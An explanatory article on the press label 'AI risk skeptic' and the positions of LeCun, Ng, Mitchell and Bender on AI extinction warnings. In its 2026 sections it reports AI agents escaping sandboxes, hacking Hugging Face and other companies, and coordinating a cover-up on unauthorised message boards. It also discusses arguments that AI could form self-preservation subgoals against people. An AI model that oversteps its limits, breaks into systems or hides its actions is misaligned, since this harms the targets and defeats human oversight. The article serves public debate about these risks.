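# "AI risk skeptic": the press label for critics of AI extinction warnings

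## What the label means and how the press uses it

People use "AI risk skeptic" for someone they believe doubts that artificial intelligence endangers humanity's survival. "X-risk skeptic" and "AI doom skeptic" are variants. For example, Towards Data Science's podcast introduction *Existential risk from AI* presents the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as a prominent voice "on the skeptical side of this argument". The argument is about existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. The introduction therefore describes Mitchell as unconvinced by the case for that risk, but leaves her reasons to the episode.

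Besides Mitchell, the people most often associated with the label are Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who used to run AI research at Meta; Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They reject the warnings for different reasons, some of which are incompatible.

The label is easily confused with several related ones. An "AI skeptic" doubts that AI is as capable, useful or intelligent as its makers claim, which is a broader and rather different position. "Doomer" is an often hostile name for someone who thinks AI-caused extinction is likely or deserves serious attention. "AI risk denier", modelled on "climate denier", is a hostile name for someone who dismisses AI dangers.

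### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

An extinction warning is a public claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Two documents brought such claims into the general news in 2023. In March, an open letter asked developers to pause work on powerful AI systems for six months. Its 1,100 signatories, mostly people who build or study technology, included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who cofounded Apple. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the signatories worried about jobs and about whether AI might already be on a path to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

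In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng replied a week later in a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, though he noted that scientists he respects had signed the statement.

The letter and the statement ask for different things. Someone could oppose the pause as bad policy and still think extinction is a real possibility, or support the pause and doubt the extinction risk. But from the start, people treated opposition to the pause and doubt about extinction as one position. The introduction to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a forum post, describes both men as "highly skeptical of the pause and more generally of 'AI doomerism'".

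The subject drew wide attention again in the late summer of 2026. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, recounts the events that led up to this. In July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of the tech company Hugging Face. Outside researchers later established that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and an attempted cover-up on message boards they had built without permission. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had broken into four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one.

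On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Franzen (2026) recounts these events in the VentureBeat article *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He takes the skeptical side and is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

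### Where the term comes from

AI researchers described themselves as skeptical of such scenarios long before newspapers took an interest. In 2009 a panel of the main American AI society, the AAAI, studied the possible loss of human control over computers. It used the word approvingly, reporting that its own experts were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

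Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel as an example of skepticism to overcome. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines AI risk skeptics as people who dismiss or doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" about superintelligent AI. They may doubt how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or whether safety research is worth the money. AI risk deniers go further and reject any concern, even about systems already in use. Yampolskiy says he adapts this vocabulary from writing on other kinds of science denial, and a footnote cites Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He compares AI developers with the tobacco and oil companies that played down the harm their products did. His other explanations for skepticism include ignorance of the literature, expertise in the wrong branch of AI, and cognitive bias.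 He also calls the skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

The climate comparison is weaker than it looks. Climate scientists can point to a long record of measurements, while Yampolskiy relies on a consensus within the AI safety community, a field that people tend to enter because they already think the danger is real. The open letters and industry coalitions he cites show broad agreement that AI should be safe and beneficial, which is a much weaker claim than that it may kill everyone. He concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is not as strong and cannot yet be tested, so it is reasonable to call doubts about them "skepticism" rather than "denial".

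His list of about thirty-five objections, in six groups, is also a strange mixture. It includes "Superintelligence is Impossible", as one would expect, but also "AI Can't be Safe" and "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Someone who believes that AI can never be made safe accepts that it is dangerous and doubts that the danger can be fixed.

In 2023, two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published a longer version, *AI Risk Skepticism*. It sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Ng is listed under that heading for holding that the future is too uncertain for worries about advanced AI to mean much. The introduction describes skeptics more favorably, as measured and discerning people who, unlike deniers, grant that AI poses some risks and want more research into how large they are. The rest of the survey sets out to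 refute both groups. The campaign group PauseAI has since condensed it into a page of ready answers, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*.

Internet forums where people had argued about AI risk for years used the same phrase more as a category for posts. LessWrong, the best known of them, had a tag for such posts by March 2023, the month of the pause letter. The tag, *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, collected "object-level reasons to be skeptical", meaning reasons about AI itself rather than the motives of the people who worry about it. The tagged posts include Katja Grace's 2022 essay on counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI. A later version of the tag, *AI Risk Skepticism*, defines the view as the belief that the risks are "overstated or misunderstood". Neither wording implies that the skeptics are mistaken.

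"AI risk skepticism" and "AI skepticism" are sometimes used to mean the same thing. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety work. On its forum, EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* tag covers skepticism about arguments that advanced AI "poses a catastrophic or existential risk". Another copy of the site uses the same definition for a tag named *AI skepticism*.

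It is not known who coined the term. Yampolskiy says he first used "AGI risk skepticism" in a paper he co-wrote in 2014 and "AI risk denier" in 2015. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) That puts both terms at least eight years before the pause letter.

### What journalists have written

Journalists use looser wordings, which vary with the person and the occasion. Many descriptions of LeCun appeared in quick succession after a Meta event in Paris in June 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, covered the event for Fortune's AI newsletter, and Taylor did so for the same magazine a day later. The next month, ABC News discussed LeCun alongside Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, in a story excerpted in AI Now Institute's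 *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). ITPro's profile *Who is Yann LeCun?* and Axios' advice piece *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) use two other descriptions.

The press has given Bender at least three labels, one each from TIME, the San Francisco public radio station KQED in *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, and the Financial Times, whose headline she records on her website's *Media* page. Josh Marshall gave one to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

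| Date | Outlet | Person | Wording | Where it stands | Reason given alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Fortune (Kahn) | LeCun | "calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'" | Newsletter headline | Partly: he predicts that language models are a passing fad |
| 15 June 2023 | Fortune (Taylor) | LeCun | "more optimistic" | News text | Yes, over several paragraphs |
| July 2023 | ABC News (AI Now Institute) | LeCun, Myers West | "have balked" | News text | Not for LeCun; one line for Myers West |
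| 7 September 2023 | TIME | Bender | "machine-learning myth buster" | Profile text | Yes |
| 20 June 2025 | Financial Times (Bender) | Bender | "AI sceptic" | Interview headline | Only "The emperor has no clothes" |
| 15 October 2025 | KQED | Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna | "AI hype busters" | Podcast introduction | Briefly |
| 4 May 2026 | Axios | LeCun | "AI godfather" | Headline | Yes, in the text |
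| 10 September 2026 | Talking Points Memo | Marcus | "critic/skeptic of AI" | Opinion blog | Yes, in a long quotation |
| 14 September 2026 | The Nation (Futrelle) | Progressive AI critics, as a group | "AI Risk Deniers" | Opinion headline | In the text: they suspect marketing |
| Undated | ITPro | LeCun | "FUD skeptic" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) | Summary line under the headline | In the text: AI is "dumber than a cat" |
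| Undated | Towards Data Science | Mitchell | "on the skeptical side" | Podcast introduction | No |

None of these examples uses the full phrase "AI risk skeptic", which is easier to find in the surveys and on the forums. None of them covers Ng, and the closest example for him is the forum transcript. Headlines and summary lines that use a form of "skeptic" reduce the person's reasons to a slogan or leave them out. Taylor had room to include LeCun's reasons and described him only as optimistic.

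Eleven hand-picked examples show that journalists use the label this way, and that a reader can come away knowing only which side a person is on, but they don't show how common this is. There seems to be no count of the phrase in news archives. Bender's website lists 32 profiles and interviews between 2019 and mid-2026, and only the Financial Times headline contains the word "sceptic". The list isn't presented as complete after 2020 and gives only titles, but it suggests that even for Bender the label is one description among many. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) observe that criticism of the existential risk narrative appears "particularly in popular media" and name Mitchell as one of the critics, but that observation doesn't cover what journalists call them.

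### Three different doubts

The wording blurs three things a person might doubt: that AI works, that it is dangerous, and that it will cause human extinction.

Bender fits the first and the third but not the second. *Don't believe the hype about AI, scientists say* (Bailey, 2025) summarises her Financial Times interview, in which she argued that AI is bad at most tasks and that even the best systems of the time had nothing one could call intelligence. "AI sceptic" is a fair name for someone who doubts that the product works. But in August 2023 she and Hanna had published an opinion piece in Scientific American, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". An extract in *News*, a page on the website for their book The AI Con, mentions the disempowerment of the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. These are present harms, meaning damage that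 people attribute to AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and lost work. "AI sceptic" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that Bender thinks AI is harmless.

LeCun and Bender both reject the extinction warnings but agree on little else. LeCun told reporters in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. His doubts about AI's abilities are limited to today's language models. Longterm Wiki, in its summary of a 2024 news article on him, describes him as "not a complete AGI skeptic".

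Even the third doubt can be limited to a particular period. The full title of Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) ends with "by 2030", and in the line below it Marcus says that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. He was responding to a television interview in which Coxon had said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do anytime soon, but called his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible. Marshall reasonably concluded that Marcus found the warning too alarmist about timing but still "not something to laugh off". This position seems odd for someone introduced as a "critic/skeptic of AI" unless the reader already knows which doubt the label refers to.

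The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against the view that AI agents can do very little. It is less direct evidence against the view that they are capable but people will keep control of them, and hardly any evidence against the view that AI is dangerous but will not kill everyone.

The Nation gives the same people two labels, "AI Risk Deniers" in the headline and "AI skeptics on social media" in the text. In the article, Futrelle criticizes progressives who dismissed the agent incidents and Coxon's resignation as marketing by the AI companies. He objects, with reason, that nobody explained how a departing employee who attacks his company is advertising it. Marshall, writing four days earlier about what looks like the same reaction, called them "left-leaning AI critics" and thought their distrust of the industry "very reasonable",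 if too reflexive. Futrelle also mentions observers who doubted that rogue agents were about to take over the world but still saw that a malicious person could turn a swarm of them on a water plant, and he does not count these observers among the deniers.

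## What LeCun, Ng, Mitchell and Bender each object to

### LeCun: people will keep AI under control

LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people one day, but thinks people will stay in charge of them. He told the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023) that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. He argues that nobody can yet say how to make human-level AI safe because it hasn't been invented, just as nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930. He expects it to arrive gradually, with engineers starting with systems much less intelligent than people, running them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and making them smarter step by step. If safe versions turn out to be impossible, "we're just not going to build it". He compares this to the nuclear-powered car, which people took seriously in the 1950s and then dropped as too dangerous.

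LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are an "off-ramp" from the highway to intelligent machines, as he put it in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He would replace them with systems that have hard-wired objectives, designed so that they cannot produce an output that breaks their guardrails. He admitted that nobody had built such a system, "so we don't know if it works". He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, arguing that evolution gave that wish to social species with hierarchies and that orangutans are clever without it.

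Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, answered the orangutan argument in the same series of interviews. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach if you still exist, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal, and controlling your surroundings helps with that. In September 2026, Hinton similarly warned that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on evolution. LeCun's guardrails are supposed to block such subgoals, but he compares writing them to writing laws for people, and people often find loopholes in laws.

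The jet engine comparison also has a problem, because it relies on trial and error, which works only if people survive the early failures and can learn from them. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that thousands of passengers died while aviation was becoming safe.

LeCun was just as confident in the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" refers to the recent agent incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor oversight. He says the agents did what people had asked them to do and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He adds that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

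That explanation may well be right, but it weakens his earlier argument. In June 2023 he told reporters, according to Fortune, that people "are not stupid enough" to hand enormous power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Three years later the sandboxes failed at one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. He can still say that better ones are possible, but his case for staying calm depended on companies building them. It is also unclear who, if anyone, asked the agents to attempt a cover-up.

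Bengio now agrees with LeCun that safe designs are possible. Fortune (2026) describes his plan for a core model that has no agenda and only makes honest predictions. Developers could then build more capable systems on top of it and audit them. But he thinks most leading labs are moving towards agents instead. So the two men disagree partly about what companies will choose to do.

### Ng: the fears are far-fetched and help the largest companies

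Ng objects both to extinction warnings and to the rules they might lead to. He finds the scenario far-fetched, as the title of his 2023 letter shows. In an interview the same year, he argued that fear of extinction helps large companies win rules that hurt their open-source rivals, who release models for anyone to download and modify. A company with thousands of employees can afford a licensing process, but a small team may not be able to. A developer who gives a model away also can't promise what strangers will do with it.

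All of this could be true even if the danger is real. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped lead the call for a pause, compared AI to medicine in his own interview with The Hub. Drug companies have to persuade a regulator that a product is safe before they sell it, and he thinks biotechnology thrives because of this. A rule can protect both big companies and the public, so Ng's point is better as an argument about how to write the rules than as evidence about extinction. On the objection that the scenario is too remote, Bengio said he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years off, because the world had done so little about climate change in several decades.

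### Mitchell: the scenarios misunderstand intelligence

Mitchell doubts that machines will surpass people soon enough to plan for, while LeCun takes it for granted that they will. In 2023 she told The Hub that AI systems have "no agency of their own" and no desires, and that people project minds onto anything that talks. Her example was a widely repeated story in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, hired a human worker online to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 had no access to the web, and that a person had typed everything in and brought up the hiring site.

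She also argued that much of what people know comes from having bodies and acting in the world, and never gets written down for a model to learn. The only extinction scenario she found at all plausible was a human using AI as a weapon, but she didn't believe that one either, because modern societies have many layers of protection against a sudden shock.

In Tegmark's most interesting scenario, companies that let AI make their decisions outcompete companies that don't, and the same happens with armies and governments, until people control very little and the economy has no use for them. This could happen without malice and without machines having desires. When an interviewer put a version of this to Mitchell, she rejected it, saying she saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough. That forecast has held up poorly. She was right about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, but the agents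 that attacked Hugging Face acted without a human typing in each step.

More recently, in *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) describes AI abilities as profoundly uneven, excellent on some problems and surprisingly bad on similar ones. A model's skill at one task is a much weaker guide to its other skills than a person's would be. She cites OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A machine like this could outdo every mathematician and still fail at something a child can do. This unevenness isn't obviously reassuring. It might make the machine fail at a long plan against humanity, but it would also make it hard to trust with a power grid.

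### Bender: the word "AI" is part of the problem

Bender argues that "AI" is not one coherent thing. If she is right, the question of how likely "AI" is to kill everyone is badly formed. She also regards extinction talk as hype that hides the kind of harms she was writing about before the extinction letters. In 2021 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of ever larger language models.

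In 2026 she also criticized how the news decided who counted as an expert after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The science writer Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

The point about the noun is a fair criticism of loose talk, but a careful warning can avoid the word. Someone can warn about programs that pursue goals by themselves, write software and resist shutdown without mentioning translation tools or face recognition. The charge of distraction assumes that extinction is unlikely. If the chance were one in ten, few people would call it a distraction, however serious the other harms. Some researchers have tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

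### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on June 22, 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. The audience voted before and after the debate. At the start, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

The closing vote is less clear. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the video showed 61% to 39%, but that the voting system had apparently broken down and the organizers asked people to vote by email. The later tally was 64% to 36%. Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people replied. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, while a blog post, *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, reports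 a four-point gain for them. Rounding could explain the difference.

Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the figures show only a net swing of three points. The swing would be the same if 13% had switched one way and 10% the other. Because the number of email votes is unknown, even the direction of the swing is doubtful. The figures do show that about two thirds of those voting supported the motion in both votes.

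A vote against the motion also couldn't show which argument had persuaded the voter. Von Wendt, who thinks the danger is real and calls himself heavily biased, listed the speakers' positions in a table. According to the table, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, said that good people would have better AI than bad people, and feared that too much caution would stifle innovation. Mitchell didn't think superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, said that AI wouldn't make existing threats much worse, and feared that too much caution would draw attention away from real short-term risks. The interviews with The Hub support most of this account.

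Mitchell's and LeCun's reasons conflict. LeCun's plans for controlling superhuman machines are premature if Mitchell is right that AI will stay below human level for a long time. If LeCun is right about where AI is going, Mitchell loses her main reason for confidence, and safety depends entirely on his untested design. The motion also left unclear whether a danger that engineers are expected to fix still counts as a threat, and LeCun in effect voted as though it does not.

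### How the four compare

In the table, "not stated" and the dashes refer only to the statements discussed so far. All four critics have said a great deal elsewhere. A dash marks a question that Ng's two arguments don't address.

| | LeCun | Ng | Mitchell | Bender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable can AI become? | More capable than people, but not through language models alone | Too uncertain to justify worry now (2023) | Below human level for a long time (2023); very uneven (2026) | Bad at most tasks (2025); "AI" is not one thing |
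| Can people control it? | Yes, with good design and testing | – | Yes, it is a tool without desires (2023) | Not stated |
| How serious are present harms? | Manageable; AI helps to fix some of them | – | Serious, but not existential | Serious, and the proper subject of debate |
| Why do others issue warnings? | Delusion, and an agenda to push | Fear helps large companies against open-source rivals | Belief in the importance of their own work; marketing | Hype |
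| What regulation is needed? | Safety standards, but no slowdown | None that hurts open source | Government rules, about which she is hopeful (2023) | Not stated |

LeCun and Bender are the hardest pair to put under one label, because on almost any question about AI in use today, Bender is the one warning of harm. LeCun told TIME that Meta's software had gone from catching about 25% of hate speech automatically to 95% within five years, and he counts this among AI's benefits. In May 2026 he told Axios that the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs is "ridiculously stupid".

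Mitchell and Ng differ over government regulation of AI. Mitchell said in 2023 that she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate it, though she noted that companies that publicly ask for rules also lobby against them. Ng worries that the companies will get the rules they want.

### What the progress of 2026 has changed

Some of the critics' claims about what models cannot do are now out of date. In 2023 LeCun said that language models couldn't plan and that keeping a top system running for an hour without a crash was hard enough. Both claims were reasonable at the time but no longer hold. By late 2026 AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

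LeCun has partly adjusted his position. In Seoul on October 12, he said that today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean news report on his rejection of an AI slowdown (Park, 2026). That is a large exception, because an agent needs software skills to get out of a leaky sandbox. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, which is milder than calling them "intrinsically unsafe".

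LeCun's bet that such models would vanish by mid-2028 looks poor, since the leading systems are still built on them. His larger claim is still open. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes it as the view that the industry is heading for a "dead end" unless it builds systems that understand the physical world, and a proof in pure mathematics is not evidence for or against that. Bender's view that AI is bad at most tasks is no longer true of mathematics or programming. Whether those systems have any intelligence depends on how one defines it.

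The proofs provide much less evidence about control. A mathematical proof is easy to supervise in that someone can check every step, and a wrong proof harms nobody. Control is about what a system does when its goal conflicts with an instruction, or when nobody is checking. Skill at mathematics also doesn't show that a system will develop the subgoals Hinton and Bengio describe. So the new results mainly weaken the argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous, which Mitchell relied on more than LeCun did. The Hugging Face attack is a greater challenge to LeCun's position than any theorem.

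### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The four also disagree about why anyone would issue these warnings, and in 2026 this became a public argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in The Intercept, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centers and to AI in classrooms. She argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them "regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe". Ball, in Prospect, goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story, helped by journalists who assume that the people building the technology must know best.

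Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the same charge as the industry's critics. Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls it clearly false that companies are using extinction warnings to hype their products, distract people from present harms, or get rules that shut out competitors. Many of the people most worried have no company to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Several researchers have left AI companies to issue warnings, and some, he says, gave up or risked millions of dollars to do it. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when Amodei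 didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017 Amodei was talking about getting AI developers to cooperate instead of racing.

This is strong evidence that the worry is sincere, and it makes it very hard to argue that the warnings were invented for marketing. Ball's own article also weakens that argument, since he traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling a chatbot. Even LeCun agrees with Alexander that the warnings would make a terrible marketing plot. He told Forlini that "AI can kill us all" is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Mitchell, his debate partner in Toronto, had called such claims "great marketing".

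Alexander's evidence is weaker against Lennard, because a sincere belief can still benefit the person who holds it. Amodei could have held his view since 2013 and still benefit today from rules that only a rich company can follow, or from headlines about 2030 that draw attention away from data centers. The evidence also leaves part of Ball's complaint unanswered. Ball asks why building a technology should make someone an authority on the fate of humanity, and most of Alexander's independent experts are AI researchers.

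Arguments from motive apply just as easily to the skeptics. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. LeCun runs AMI Labs, which would benefit if investors lost faith in language models, and Alexander points out that the only "godfather of AI" who isn't worried has a $3 billion AI business. When LeCun worked at Meta, he told TIME that there was "no question" the job colored his opinion to some extent.

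## Who accepts the label and who rejects it

### What the four have said about the name

Of the four critics, only Mitchell seems to have said publicly what she thinks of being called a skeptic. In a podcast interview, she said she doesn't necessarily think of herself as an AI skeptic, since she works in AI and expects it to produce interesting results. She dislikes both that label and "AI critic". She thinks people who criticize current methods get labeled as skeptics of AI in general, and she had seen an article that called them AI deniers. She was objecting to the broader label "AI skeptic", so it's unclear whether she would mind being called skeptical of extinction warnings.

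Neither LeCun nor Ng seems to have said whether he accepts the label. Their views on AI risk don't settle the question, because someone can agree with a description and still dislike the name. Bender lists the "AI sceptic" headline on her website, but that doesn't mean she accepts the label. The closest she has come to discussing it is an essay about a different word.

### Bender and the "schism"

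After the pause letter of March 2023, some researchers who study present harms criticized it for dwelling on speculative dangers. Journalists began writing about a split between "AI safety", whose members worry about losing control of powerful systems, and "AI ethics", whose members work on discrimination and other present harms. Bender objected to this description in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*.

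A schism is a split in something that used to be whole, and Bender's title denies that AI safety and AI ethics have that kind of history. She also explains where she thinks the fear of extinction comes from, in an account that *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites several times. She traces AI safety's concerns to eugenics, and she thinks extinction appeals to elites as a topic because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". She concludes that AI safety has nothing of value to offer. If she is right, journalists who present AI safety and AI ethics as halves of one field give AI safety a standing it hasn't earned.

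The historical part of Bender's claim is well supported. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. They say the two communities have in many cases barely interacted. Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* cites a network analysis in which Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaboration stays inside one community or the other. When they removed the top 1% of authors who bridge the two, the connection disappeared entirely. The network analysis is weaker evidence for Bender than the histories are, because a single field that had split in two could show the same pattern.

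Her conclusion doesn't follow from the history, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The point about elites might explain why they find extinction interesting, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Bristow and colleagues make a similar objection when they write that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together", so that critics have to separate them one by one.

Bristow and colleagues also think two camps are too few. The other groups they list include open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians, and "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to advance faster. People in any of these groups may disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, or whether AI companies have too much power. Bender also divides the debate into two groups, so this objection applies to her account as well as the journalists'. But Bristow and colleagues agree that the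 two communities' basic disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control, so a label for people who doubt the extinction warnings does mark a real disagreement.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of handling the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, share a venue while talking past each other, or map the disagreements and work together where they can. They recommend the last of these, starting with shared problems. To identify these problems, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

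This shows that the two fields could cooperate, but it doesn't address Bender's objection to AI safety's worldview, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave worldviews aside. They also sort papers into two camps by the conference, laboratory or researcher each came from, so their method can't show whether there are more than two.

Like "schism," the label "AI risk skeptic" arguably places Bender inside a debate about extinction as someone who answers no. This naturally extends her argument, but she doesn't seem to have made the point herself.

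### The quarrel over "AI skeptic"

Other people have claimed the wider label with some pride. In December 2024, after attending an AI conference in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Outside critics, who post on social media and write newsletters, think AI "is fake and sucks", while inside critics, who build or study AI, think it "is real and dangerous".

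Newton sided with the insiders. By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that could support a large and profitable industry, and he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users. He worried that people who expect a bubble to burst won't prepare for systems that keep improving. He discussed one outsider, Gary Marcus, at length. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought Marcus's arguments gave academic credibility to people who do.

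In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called himself "one of the better-known AI skeptics" and said that skepticism is a fair subject for criticism. But he rejected the division into two camps as a "false dichotomy", because a stupid AI can be dangerous too. A system blind to facts can produce propaganda, and an army might choose targets with one that makes things up. Marcus thought language models were close to their limits but wouldn't "bet the entire species on it", and he wanted work on a global treaty to start at once. He also denied that skeptics comfort anyone, writing that they document risks and criticize people like LeCun who play those risks down.

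David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, calls himself "generally speaking, an AI skeptic" in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He admits that he has probably posted some version of the "fake and sucks" line while laughing at a headline, but he objects to Newton defining a whole camp by its most flippant remarks. His example of a serious critique concerns a product that is dangerous because it doesn't work. ShotSpotter is a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Early coverage focused on the risk of surveillance, which assumed that the system worked. A later audit found that it wasted officers' time, and Karpf says that police harassed Black residents because of its errors.

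Newton replied in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and according to Karpf, he still thought his framing was fair. By then each side was accusing the other of intellectual dishonesty, though Marcus conceded in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton's concern about superintelligence was legitimate.

The most detailed reply came from Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he writes "I'm an AI Skeptic" and divides what he calls a movement into eight groups. He gives Marcus, who fits several of them, a separate ninth category.

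| Riley's group | What its members doubt or fear | Some of the people he names |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models reason poorly, and making them bigger won't produce human-level AI | Mitchell, François Chollet |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language isn't the same as understanding | Tom McCoy, Ev Fedorenko |
| Art and literature | AI imitates something essentially human | Ted Chiang |
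| Education | Students will let AI do their thinking | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| "The DAIR wing", after a research nonprofit | AI is a new tool of oppression | Timnit Gebru, Bender |
| "The neo-Luddite wing" | AI is bad business and bad for workers | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| "Skeptics of AI Doom" | AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical skeptics | The models have limits and odd failures that people should understand | Simon Willison |

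Riley thinks only the neo-Luddites come close to Newton's description. When he pressed Newton for names other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the site Pivot to AI, both of which belong to that group.

Only the "Skeptics of AI Doom" are defined by their view of extinction, so most of this movement focuses on other issues. A footnote lists LeCun and Bengio as "adjacent" to the movement because both think language models are limited. Their views on extinction would put them on opposite sides, as they were at the Munk Debate.

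Riley drew up this list himself and expected some of the technical group to resist the label. Willison (2024), a programmer, wrote that his own placement "sounds right to me". Judging by her interview, Mitchell might not agree with hers.

Newton was closer to the truth about the pace of progress. In December 2024, Marcus still listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved. By October 2026, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, could cite an OpenAI model that had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But Newton's two camps still leave out LeCun, who expects powerful AI but doesn't fear it.

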